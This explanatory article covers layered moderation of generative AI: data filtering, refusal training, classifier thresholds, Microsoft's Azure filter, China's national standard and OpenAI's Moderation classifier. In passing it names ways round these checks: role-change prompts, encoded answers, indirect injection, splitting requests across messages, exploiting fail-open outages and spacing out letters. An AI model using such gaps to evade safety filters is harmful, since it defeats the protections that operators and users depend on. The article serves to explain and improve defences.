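# Layered moderation of AI systems: filtering training data, prompts and outputs with classifiers

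## Where moderation can be applied and how a classifier decides

Content moderation is the practice of finding and removing material that is illegal, harmful or against a service's rules. It developed on websites where people post comments, pictures and videos, and the large platforms do it with a mix of software, user reports and human reviewers. Generative AI systems, which write text or make images on request, changed the task because the service itself produces the material, seconds after someone asks for it, and nearly every item is new. Developers have responded by placing checks at several points, called moderation layers: on the data a model learns from, on the model's trained behaviour, on each prompt, and on each answer before it reaches the user.

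Moderation systems use several layers because any one of them can fail. The International AI Safety Report (2025), a review for policymakers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence-in-depth and extends it to monitoring after release. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an account of a later edition, compares the layers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid part of one slice covers a hole in another. The strategy works only if the layers have different weaknesses. If the same cleverly worded prompt gets past every layer, the extra layers add expense but little protection.

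Most layers rely on a safety classifier, a model that scores content for a given kind of harm, such as hate speech or help with weapons. It is separate from the model that writes the answer, and usually much smaller.

### Three kinds of intervention

The Google Research paper *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar et al., 2023) was one of the first on moderating generative AI. It sorted the available methods into training data mitigations, in-model controls, and input and output filters.

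Training data mitigations remove material from the data, or add to it, before training. An image model that never trained on sexually explicit pictures will probably be much worse at making them. In-model controls change the model itself. The paper defines them as changes to the architecture, but its example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, instead adjusts the model's internal weights using people's judgements of its answers. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is also an in-model control. Input and output filters are additional machine-learning systems around the generating model. The service does not pass on prompts that the input filter flags, or show users results that the output filter flags.

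Developers can add a filter and see results almost at once, whereas changing the data or the model may require new data, expensive data filtering or retraining. Hao and colleagues concentrated on filters for this reason.

Measures also differ in who can undo them. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, studied websites where people upload and download AI models. They call a measure "deep" if it changes how the model operates, through its parameters or training data, and "shallow" if it only puts guardrails around use, such as a list of forbidden words. Anyone who downloads a model can usually delete the filters, because they are separate code. Deep measures are part of the downloaded model, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the controls that AI providers can apply while a model runs, cites evidence that users can disable them with further training. So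 a company that keeps its model on its own servers can rely on filters in a way that the publisher of a downloadable model cannot.

Some newer tools don't fit neatly into this scheme. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An exchange classifier reads the prompt and the answer together, so it is neither purely an input filter nor purely an output filter. A probe is a small classifier that reads the generating model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing text. It works as a filter because it doesn't change the model, but only someone with access to the model's internals can install one.

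### One request, from training data to answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed.

The first decision came long before, when the developer filtered the web pages from which the model would learn, some of which discussed this subject. A data filter has only the text of the page and no information about the people who will later use the model, though the same paragraph can protect a family or help a poisoner. Gorwa and Veale make a similar point about limits designed into a model so that later users cannot easily undo them. These methods require a clear set of harms at training time, which they consider daunting for a tool with so many uses. Common data filters target rather few harms. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined four well-documented filters and found that they targeted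 hateful or toxic language and explicit sexual content. None was built to catch privacy violations or breaches of intellectual property, and a dry page about cleaning products would very likely have passed all four.

The next step was refusal training, in which the developer showed the model which requests to decline and how to handle doubtful ones. This training takes effect whenever the model writes. It lets the chatbot give partial answers, such as warning against certain combinations while leaving out anything resembling a procedure. Its weakness is that the system that has to refuse is also the one the user is trying to persuade. A prompting strategy that gets past such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

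An input filter reads the question before the model generates anything. Stopping a harmful exchange at this point uses the least computing, because the model has not started an answer. But the filter has to judge the question without knowing the reply. The words "poisonous gas" and "mix" look bad, even though the answer might consist entirely of safety advice. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), researchers at Microsoft and the company Goodfire, compared filter placements in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*. Their explanation for part of the results is that a model with good refusal training safely handles many prompts that an input filter would have blocked.

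A model can also produce harmful content by accident from a neutral prompt, which contains nothing for an input filter to detect. Hao and colleagues count this as a safety failure, and they give the example of an image model that turns prompts containing the word "lesbian" into sexual pictures.

An output filter checks the actual answer, so it can distinguish a warning from harmful instructions, but it runs after the model has already done the computing. If the service waits for the complete answer before checking it, the user cannot watch the text appear as the model writes it. When the model can use tools, for instance to send a message or run a program, Hu and colleagues note that a check on the response cannot prevent an action that has already run. An output filter that reads only the answer may also miss its meaning, because an answer in agreed code words looks harmless without the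 prompt that set up the code.

Anthropic's exchange classifier is meant to get around several of these limits. It assesses the prompt first, then checks the answer together with the prompt as the model writes, a batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The service can stop a reply partway through, but the user will already have received the text sent before that point.

### From text to a score, and from a score to a decision

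Some filters work without a classifier. The simplest is a blocklist, which removes any text containing a listed word. One example, which Stranisci and colleagues included in their study, is the list of sexual vocabulary used to filter the C4 web dataset. It ignores context, so it also removes sex education material that contains a listed term. Social media platforms also use hash matching, which compares an upload with stored fingerprints of known illegal images. Gorwa and Veale point out that this is of little use against generative models, because their outputs are mostly new. Classifiers are needed to predict whether such unfamiliar content is harmful.

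A classifier learns from examples that carry labels, harmful or harmless, and afterwards assigns a score to content it has never met. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues describe is simple enough to write out in full:

$$p = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of the generating model's activations at token $t$. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight from $W$, adds the products and a constant $b$, and passes the sum through the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. A sum of 2 gives a score of about 0.88, and a sum of −3 gives about 0.05. A single odd token could wrongly raise the score, so during training the researchers average the sums over a sliding window of neighbouring tokens. A large language model working as a classifier does far more computing, but its result is used in the same way.

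To turn a classifier's score into a decision, the operator picks a threshold and flags everything that scores above it. Hu and colleagues used a Microsoft service that grades text as Safe, Low, Medium or High, and flagged anything graded Medium or above. According to Ansari, customers of Google's cloud platform can choose one of five threshold settings for each of four categories (hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material), but they cannot adjust its filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data.

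Two numbers describe how well a classifier performs at a given threshold. Recall is the share of harmful items it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. The table gives made-up counts for one classifier at two thresholds, on 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Recall | False positive rate |
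|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 200 | 9,800 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 9,950 | 70% | 0.5% |

Raising the threshold lets through 150 more harmless prompts, but also 20 more harmful ones. Only a better classifier, not a different threshold, avoids this tradeoff. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a paper on classifiers of this kind, notes that false positives may block legitimate speech and false negatives may let harmful content through.

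The table also shows that most flags can be wrong even when the false positive rate is only 2%. At the lower threshold the classifier raises 290 flags, and only 90 of them, or 31%, are correct (this share is called precision). Harmless prompts far outnumber harmful ones, so even 2% of them is more than the number of harmful prompts caught. If there were only one harmful prompt among the 10,000 harmless ones, the classifier would still raise about 200 false alarms.

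Operators of large services therefore often start by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. In their early experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. Very few of those conversations concern weapons of mass destruction, so the refusal rate is close to the false positive rate. In the table's example, about ten harmless prompts would be wrongly flagged at that rate, and recall would be whatever the classifier achieved at that threshold.

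All of this takes for granted that somebody knows which items are harmful, and here the measurements get softer. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes such classifiers as bounded by their fixed lists of categories and finite sets of labelled examples. The comparison by Stranisci and colleagues bears this out. They gave the same web sentences to three classifiers of equal size, from three organisations, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two of them, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, reached 0.60 with each other. Meta's Llama Guard reached only 0.34 and 0.30 with those two. The researchers trace the gap to Meta's categories, which give heavy weight to intellectual property and privacy. (These classifiers normally judge chat messages, so stray sentences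 from web pages may exaggerate the disagreement.)

Two student annotators would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that a classifier had flagged. This figure should not be read as a false positive rate. The researchers chose the 500 sentences in the sample partly because the systems disagreed about them, and the annotators judged whether a document should be removed rather than whether it was unsafe. Recall and false positive rates always depend on whose labels are used to measure them.

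### Three arrangements that go by the name of "ensemble"

An ensemble combines the results of several classifiers into one decision. People use the word for arrangements that behave quite differently.

In the most common arrangement, each classifier detects a different kind of harm, such as hate, sexual content or self-harm, and a flag from any one is enough to flag the text. The Microsoft service in the study by Hu and colleagues returns a separate severity for each category, and the researchers treated a text as flagged if any category reached Medium. One classifier's result is not used to check another's, and each classifier adds both coverage and its own false positives.

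Other ensembles use several classifiers to make the same decision. Hu and colleagues graded part of their results by majority vote among three language-model judges, two of them the same model with different instructions, which decided whether a text was toxic. A majority vote overrules a mistake made by one judge but not one shared by two, and judges built on the same model may well share some mistakes. Combining classifiers that use different information therefore looks more promising. Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a classifier that reads only the text, and found that the two seemed to pick up complementary signals.

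A cascade runs classifiers in sequence. The first uses little compute and checks every item, passing only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to 2001 work by Viola and Jones on finding objects in images, where a quick test discarded the great majority of image regions and the heavier computation ran only on the rest.

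In a cascade, a flag at the first stage has mild consequences. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the service sent exchanges flagged by the first classifier to a second, better classifier instead of refusing them. They could therefore set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attack examples, and accept that about 10% of all traffic would go to the second stage. The first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second. If the second classifier uses one unit per exchange, then 100 exchanges take roughly 33 units at the first stage and 10 at the second, so the first classifier accounted for about 77% of the total. The weakness of this design is that the second classifier never checks a harmful exchange that the first one misses.

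How the errors of combined classifiers add up or cancel depends above all on whether the classifiers make the same mistakes.

### What a service does after a flag

Developers usually delete flagged text from a training set. An operator has more options with a live request, and Hu and colleagues argue that choosing among them deserves as much thought as choosing where to put the filter.

The simplest response to a flag is blocking. The user gets a notice or a refusal instead of an answer, so a mistaken flag makes a legitimate request fail.

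A service can instead rewrite a flagged response. In the version that Hu and colleagues built, a second model turns the response into a safe one or into a refusal that fits the context. The same filter then checks the new text once, and the service blocks it if it is flagged again. This second check establishes only that the new text passes the filter, so harmful content that the filter cannot recognise gets through, whether it is in the original response or the rewrite.

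Fallback means sending a flagged request to a less capable model. The user still receives a reply, and if the request was correctly flagged, that model is less able to provide dangerous information.

Human reviewers can exercise judgement that classifiers lack, but they are too slow and expensive for most chat traffic. *Safety Reconstructed* recommends human review for high-impact decisions. Its success depends on which cases reach the reviewer. Gorwa and Veale describe Civitai, a site for sharing image models, which promised that a moderator would look at new images from any model marked as depicting a real person or a minor. It seemed to rely on uploaders to mark their models, and people who want to make abusive images have a strong incentive not to.

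The remaining option is to act against the account. Ansari reports that Anthropic's usage policy provides for throttling a customer's access, then suspending it, and finally terminating it. A provider can use such sanctions to respond to a pattern of requests over weeks, which a filter that judges one exchange at a time cannot detect. They do little against someone who can open a new account.

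## What two published specifications require: Microsoft's filter for OpenAI models and China's national standard

A specification sets out which layers a moderation system should have, what they should look for and what should happen after a flag, but not how much harmful content gets through. Two specifications are detailed enough to follow step by step: Microsoft's documentation of the filter it puts around OpenAI's models, and China's national standard for generative AI services.

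### Where the "ensemble" sentence comes from

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Azure, and surrounds them with its own filter. The October 2024 version of *Content filtering*, Microsoft's main page about that filter, states that prompts and completions run through "an ensemble of classification models". Descriptions of AI moderation often repeat this wording, which is easy to mistake for OpenAI's account of its own products. Those products have separate classifiers. The same sentence appears in a Microsoft programming guide, *Work with OpenAI content filtering in a .NET app*, whose title probably adds to the confusion. In 2025 Microsoft also used the sentence for its wider catalogue of AI models, and named its Azure AI Content Safety service as the software behind the filter.

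The main page is now Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which now uses the phrase "a set of classification models". The programming guide still used "ensemble" in May 2026. The new wording is less likely to mislead, because "ensemble" can suggest several classifiers voting on the same question.

### How the filter grades a text

A customer's application sends prompts to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program make requests of another. The filter grades each prompt, and later the model's completion, as safe, low, medium or high in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In Microsoft's October 2024 description, the filter checks the latest user message for these harms. A harmful request spread over several innocent-looking messages may therefore pass the input filter, although the output filter still checks the answer.

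The default threshold, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, is medium in all four categories, for prompts and completions alike. Low-severity content gets through.

How much this blocks depends on Microsoft's published definitions of the levels, which include examples. Under self-harm, a message from someone who is struggling with thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice is rated low, so it reaches the model. A request for instructions is rated medium or high, so the filter should block it. Under violence, violent terms in educational or historical contexts are rated safe, but historical references to genocide and the Holocaust are rated medium, even without endorsement. A pupil's question about the Holocaust fits both descriptions. Only a test can show whether the classifier rates it safe, which lets it through at the default threshold, or medium, which blocks it.

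Customers can set the threshold to low, medium or high, separately for each category and for prompts and completions. They need Microsoft's approval to switch the four harm filters off or to have them report grades without blocking anything.

A low threshold is the strictest setting because it blocks everything from low severity upwards. In its newer documentation, however, Microsoft labels the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high one "most restrictive", which contradicts both its description of the levels and its configuration guide. An administrator who trusted the labels and chose "high" to be careful would let medium-severity content through.

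### The optional classifiers

Other classifiers give a yes-or-no result instead of a severity level. One checks for prompt attacks, which are attempts by the user to make the model break its rules. Microsoft's examples include a user who tells the model that it is now a different chatbot with no limitations, and a user who asks to talk only in URL encoding, a way of writing characters as codes. Treating the second request as an attack makes sense if the output filter works poorly on encoded text, because the input filter can then stop the exchange before the model writes an encoded answer.

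Two more classifiers check completions for known material, one for existing text such as song lyrics and recipes and the other for code from public repositories. Microsoft calls all of these classifiers optional, but the prompt-attack check and both checks for known material are on by default. Customers may need to leave some of them on to be covered by Microsoft's copyright commitment.

A separate check for indirect attacks is off by default. In an indirect attack, a third party hides instructions in a document that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The check works only if the application's developer turns it on and marks which parts of the prompt are documents, and a developer who doesn't know about these attacks is unlikely to do either.

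Agents, which are models that can use tools such as a search engine or an email program, need checks at more points. A preview version of Microsoft's filter can check the user's input, each tool call the agent proposes, what the tool returns, and the final output. Checking the proposed call can stop a harmful action before it happens. But an agent's own filter settings completely replace those of the model it runs on. In Microsoft's example, a customer turns on violence detection for an agent's input and output but not for its tools, so the filter doesn't detect violent content in what the agent sends to a tool or receives from one.

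### What the caller receives

When the filter blocks a prompt, the application gets an HTTP 400 error, the web's standard code for a bad request, instead of an answer. Microsoft's sample error lists the severity in each category and which categories caused the block. These details help a developer work out why a legitimate request failed, but they also help someone who is rewording a harmful prompt until it passes.

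When the filter blocks a completion, the application still receives HTTP code 200, which normally means success. The block is recorded in a field called finish_reason, which is set to "content_filter". Otherwise the value is usually "stop", when the model has finished, or "length", when the answer has reached its maximum length. The text of a blocked answer is usually missing, although Microsoft warns that part of a long answer may occasionally come through. If the application asked for three alternative answers and the filter blocked one, only that one is marked "content_filter". An application that checks only the HTTP code will treat a blocked answer as a normal one, so Microsoft advises developers to check finish_reason every time.

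Many applications stream the answer, showing it piece by piece as the model writes it. By default, the service holds back each piece until the filter has passed it. If a later piece fails, the stream stops, and the user sees only the beginning of the answer.

Customers can instead choose asynchronous filtering, in which the text goes out immediately and the filter checks it afterwards. This removes the delay, but some harmful text may reach the screen before the filter flags it. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, by which point a short answer could be complete. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and receives the opening words before the classifier for known text ends the stream. Microsoft recommends that applications remove such text from the screen once the signal arrives, which works if the developer controls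 the display, but not if the user has already read or copied the text.

### When the filter is down

If Microsoft's filter is out of service or can't finish in time, the request goes through unfiltered, which engineers call failing open. A system that fails closed would refuse every request until the filter was working again. The only sign that Microsoft's filter has failed open is an error with the message "The contents are not filtered" in the part of the response that normally holds the filter's results.

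Failing open keeps the service running but leaves some answers unchecked. An operator might accept this if harmful requests are rare. In a hypothetical service with a million requests a day, one in 10,000 is harmful and the filter is unavailable for 0.1% of requests. Failing open leaves 1,000 requests a day unchecked, and on average one harmful request gets through every ten days. Failing closed would stop that request but also turn away almost 1,000 harmless ones every day.

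The calculation assumes that harmful requests are no more common during an outage than at other times. This is reasonable for accidental harm and casual misuse, but less so for determined attackers, who can learn that the filter isn't running from the same error message that lets developers hold back unchecked answers. For a rare but very serious harm, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, one unchecked answer may also matter more than a thousand failed requests.

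The input and output checks also belong to the same system, so a single outage could disable both, leaving the model's refusal training and Microsoft's separate abuse monitoring in place. Microsoft recommends checking for the error but leaves the response to the customer, who can choose to fail closed by programming the application to discard any answer that arrives with the error.

### China's measures and the standard behind them

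Chinese rules for generative AI begin with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. They took effect on 15 August and apply to services for the public in mainland China, not to systems that a company or research institute uses only internally. Providers must not generate content that promotes, for instance, terrorism, discrimination or the overthrow of the socialist system. A provider that discovers illegal content must act promptly, which can mean halting generation, retraining the model and reporting the matter to the authorities. Providers of services that can influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government.

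The measures don't specify how clean training data must be or how often a model should refuse. TC260, China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards, set those numbers in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). That document became the basis for GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that has been in force since 1 November 2025. Several companies that the standard covers, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, helped to draft it.

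The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but it still matters because it supports the filing process. Under the 2024 document, providers were to assess themselves against the requirements, or hire someone to do it, and submit the report when they filed. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation of the standard, says it is unclear how far the stricter parts can be enforced, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release models.

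The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern what it calls socialist core values, a group that includes subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information. Microsoft's four harm categories cover only part of this list.

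The table shows the main tests. "Acceptable" means free of the listed risks.

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample, no size given | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each medium (text, images, audio, video) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with keywords and classifiers | 10% of the data for each medium | At least 98% acceptable |
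| The model's answers to risky test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

Only the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% rate for answers are in the main text of the 2025 standard. The other figures are in an appendix of reference methods. In 2024, TC260 put these pass rates in the main text as requirements, so the final standard is softer on paper. Whether filing is any easier depends on how officials use the appendix.

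### What the Chinese numbers measure

The rules for training data require a provider to first reject any source, such as a website or a ready-made dataset, if more than 5% of the content sampled from it is illegal or unhealthy. The provider must then filter everything from the remaining sources, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks.

The appendix calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which the provider updates at least weekly. It should have at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total only 2,500, so providers can choose the subjects of the other 7,500. The appendix has no test of how many harmful texts the list catches or how many harmless ones it removes.

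A random sample of 4,000 items can estimate the overall share of bad material to within about 0.6 percentage points, but it would probably miss rare material. If one item in 100,000 contains instructions for a dangerous weapon, the sample has only about a 4% chance of including one. A provider could also pass with up to 160 unacceptable items in the sample, however serious they were.

Another weakness of the automated check is that the standard does not require it to use a different classifier from the one that filtered the data. The standard describes classifiers as tools for filtering training data and for assessing the safety of generated content, and it also lets providers use them to check the filtered data. If the same classifier does the filtering and the checking, it has already removed whatever it can recognise, so the data will pass almost by definition and only the manual check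 can reveal what the classifier missed.

The standard assesses the model's answers before any further processing, so the 90% rate measures the model's trained behaviour and not the whole service. A model that gives unacceptable answers to one in ten risky test questions can pass. A filter might catch most of those answers, but the standard sets no target for what reaches users.

The main text requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. To test the second requirement, the provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, which must cover subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and national heroes, along with gender, age and health. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these questions, or 15 in a sample of 300, so a provider can't pass by making it refuse whenever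 politics comes up. (With a sample of that size, a measured rate of 5% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 8%.) The 5% limit isn't comparable with the 0.1% refusal rate that Anthropic's researchers aimed for, because they measured ordinary conversations and these questions are sensitive by design. The test counts only refusals, so it doesn't detect evasive or one-sided answers about subjects such as Chinese history.

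Providers must also check what users type, with keywords, classifiers or other means, and take measures such as suspending service for repeated violations. In 2024 TC260 set the limit at three illegal or unhealthy inputs in a row or five in one day. The 2025 standard lets providers choose the number, as long as they announce the rule to users.

A fixed limit can unfairly penalize heavy users. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a day has about a 5% chance of reaching five flags. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster around particular subjects, so the risk would be higher for a nurse who asks about overdoses all day and lower for most other people.

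### The layers each document covers

Microsoft's filter covers the prompt and the completion, plus tool use in the preview version for agents. The documentation sets no requirements for training data or refusal training, which OpenAI handles. The Chinese standard is most detailed on those two layers. It also requires a check on prompts but is less detailed on outputs. It explicitly requires a review of generated content, with keyword lists or similar technology, only for models that run on the user's own device. For a service on the provider's servers, it requires staff who monitor and improve the quality and safety of the content, but not an output filter. Many providers probably run one anyway, since the Interim Measures hold them responsible for what their services generate.

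China's standard also has no rule for a filter that stops working. It requires backups and recovery plans, with a focus on keeping the business running, but doesn't specify whether the service may continue without its checks.

Microsoft's filter documentation gives no recall or false positive rate for any category. Microsoft says it trained and tested the text classifiers for the four harms on eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in other languages and advises customers to do their own testing. A customer whose users write in Hindi or Arabic therefore has to test how well the filter works, with no published figure even for English to compare with. Hu and colleagues at Microsoft have since included the filter in an experiment, but the results are not part of the specification.

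The Chinese standard sets numerical targets for the data and the model, but none for the input filter. To assess that filter, an evaluator reads the technical documents to confirm that a detection mechanism exists. A filter that caught only half of all harmful prompts would pass this test.

Neither document requires a particular success rate against people who keep trying to get past the safeguards. Under the Chinese standard, the provider writes its own test questions and updates them at least once a month, so it can train its model on similar ones. An attacker can see which wording failed and try another, and a model's score on a fixed list of questions doesn't measure how many attempts the attacker would need.

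## OpenAI's own moderation of training data, prompts and outputs

OpenAI moderates its chatbot, ChatGPT, mostly with its own classifiers. It describes them in a research paper, developer guides, help pages, blog posts and system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models). OpenAI explains fairly well how it built the classifiers and where it uses them, but gives much less information about how often they make mistakes. Readers also have to infer how some parts of the moderation system connect.

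### Training data

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model, has one sentence about filtering in its section on training data. OpenAI put its datasets through a processing pipeline, and the only purpose it gives is to reduce personal information. The sentence doesn't mention a safety classifier, so it is unclear whether OpenAI also removed other content, such as hateful text or material about weapons.

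According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company detects and removes child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from training data so that its models don't learn to produce it. It reports confirmed cases to the authorities, including the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main American reporting service. The post names the tools that OpenAI uses on images uploaded by users, but not the ones it uses on training data, which are probably similar.

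OpenAI can certainly filter text with classifiers. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) listed this among the possible uses of the moderation classifier they had built for the company. OpenAI also used classifiers to filter the training images for DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator, but neither fact establishes what it did for Astra.

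### Categories and labels for the Moderation API

OpenAI offers its moderation classifier to outside developers through the Moderation API. The 2022 paper remains the main account of how the company built the classifier. In its developer information on the September 2024 version, OpenAI still refers readers to a technical paper for details.

Markov and colleagues first wrote a taxonomy of five categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. They divided the first three by severity. For hateful content, the lowest level covers neutral mentions of a group and hateful remarks quoted for commentary, neither of which counts as undesired. Derogatory stereotypes come next, and threats or calls for violence are at the top. The classifier gives eight scores, one for each category and one each for sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic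 violence, which are the most severe kinds in their categories.

Any list of moderation categories involves choices that some users will dislike. Under this one, "I will kill you" counts as violence, though it might be a line from a novel. The researchers acknowledge that much of their data came from an American context and that they designed the categories to fit that context.

External annotators labelled the texts, and auditors at OpenAI checked their work. The paper's description of the labelling doesn't give the annotators' employer or country. Early instructions were imprecise, and annotators who had to rely on their own judgement produced inconsistent labels, which gave the model conflicting examples to learn from. The researchers held regular sessions to discuss borderline cases and disagreements between annotators and auditors, then rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions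 and more examples.

Random samples were a poor way to check the annotators' accuracy. About 96.6% of randomly chosen texts from OpenAI's traffic were harmless, so an annotator who marked everything as harmless would agree with a perfect auditor that often. For each category, the auditors instead checked ten texts that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the classifier gave a probability above 50%. They used the first ten to find harmless texts wrongly labelled undesired, and the second ten to get some idea of what annotators had missed. They combined both kinds of error in an F1 score, a standard average of precision and recall.

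Some labels were still wrong. To find them, the researchers periodically split the training set in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They flagged every text where the model disagreed with the label and audited a random portion of these texts. If more than 30% of the audited labels were wrong, annotators labelled all the flagged texts again.

### Finding rare examples

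Training a classifier requires many harmful examples, but OpenAI's traffic contained few. Among sampled prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. At that rate, a person would have to read nearly 600,000 randomly chosen prompts to find 100 hateful threats.

Markov and colleagues dealt with this through active learning, which uses the current classifier to choose the texts people label next. They took a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and scored every text. They then selected some texts at random, some with high scores in a category, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. They weighted groups of texts by the square root of their size, so a group 100 times larger than another received only ten times the weight. This kept the most common kinds of traffic from crowding out the rest.

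They also compared active learning with purely random selection. Both versions began with 6,000 labelled public texts. In each of three rounds, the researchers trained a classifier, scored 500,000 texts from OpenAI's traffic and sent about 2,000 of them for labelling. The table shows how much undesired content each method found. (A text can have several labels.)

| Label | Random selection | Active learning |
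|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% |
| None of these | 96.57% | 59.54% |

In a batch of 2,000 texts, random selection would find less than one hateful threat on average, while active learning would find about 13. The classifier trained with active learning also improved more in every category. But active learning depends on the classifier it is supposed to improve. If the classifier confidently scores some kind of harmful text near zero, annotators will see that text only if it is selected at random.

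### Synthetic examples and borrowed data

For some categories the researchers had almost no data to start from, so they had GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, write examples. In one template, they asked for a forum post about self-harm, with a random narrator, age, writing level and other details. They also required a particular word, such as "camera", and banned the phrase "self-harm", which presumably made it harder for the classifier to rely on that phrase.

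Synthetic text also helped to correct a bias. Early versions of the classifier rated the words "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The researchers wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in the subject with either a group of people, which makes the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which doesn't. The classifier had to learn that neither the group's name nor the insult is hateful alone. Adding 69,000 such examples to about 90,000 public ones raised its score for hateful content in OpenAI's traffic from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but its score for extremely graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic helped much more, raising these scores to 0.843 and 0.443. Performance got worse when the researchers added a very large amount of synthetic text without checking its labels.

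Public datasets had a different weakness. They consist largely of short texts from places like Twitter and Wikipedia, while prompts to OpenAI's models were much longer. To make the classifier less sensitive to this difference, the researchers tried domain adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta_z,\theta_c}\{\mathcal{L}_c + \lambda \max_{\theta_d} \mathcal{L}_d\}$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_c$ measures the classifier's errors on labelled text. A small additional network, the critic, assigns each text a number, and $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the gap between the average for public texts and the average for real traffic. Training adjusts the critic ($\theta_d$) to widen this gap, while adjusting the part of the classifier that represents the text ($\theta_z$) to close it and the part that assigns categories ($\theta_c$) to reduce errors. The constant $\lambda$, which the researchers set at 0.01, determines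 the weight given to the gap. With only public labels, the method raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the researchers had labelled examples from real traffic, it raised the score only from 0.621 to 0.632.

### One model with eight outputs

As of 2022, the finished classifier was a single small GPT model with eight small networks attached, one for each score. All eight scores depended on the GPT model's representation of the text, so disguising the text in a way that distorted this representation could lower several scores at once.

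Markov and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by deleting words from training texts until the score fell below 0.8, which left the fragment that most affected the classifier's score. Texts shrank from 722 characters to 16 on average, and the researchers estimated that about 97% of the fragments were unsafe. The others showed that the classifier performed poorly on typos and on insults with spaces between the letters. It also tended to treat the words "all immigrants." as hateful, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase were hateful.

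Only about 5% of the training texts were not in English, and as of 2022 the researchers had not rigorously tested the classifier on other languages. OpenAI reports that the September 2024 version is more accurate than its predecessor across forty languages.

### What the API returns now

OpenAI's current developer guide, *Moderation*, describes two ways to use the classifier. A developer can submit a text or image by itself, or request scores along with a generated answer. In the second case, the model writes as usual, and the application receives separate scores for the prompt and the output. The guide describes the scores as "signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision". They therefore offer protection only if the developer acts on them, whereas Microsoft's filter blocks medium-severity content by default.

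A refusal can trigger a flag because it discusses the harmful thing the user asked for, so an application that blocked every flagged output would discard some safe answers. OpenAI suggests using the scores to send doubtful cases to human reviewers or to act against accounts that repeatedly submit flagged content.

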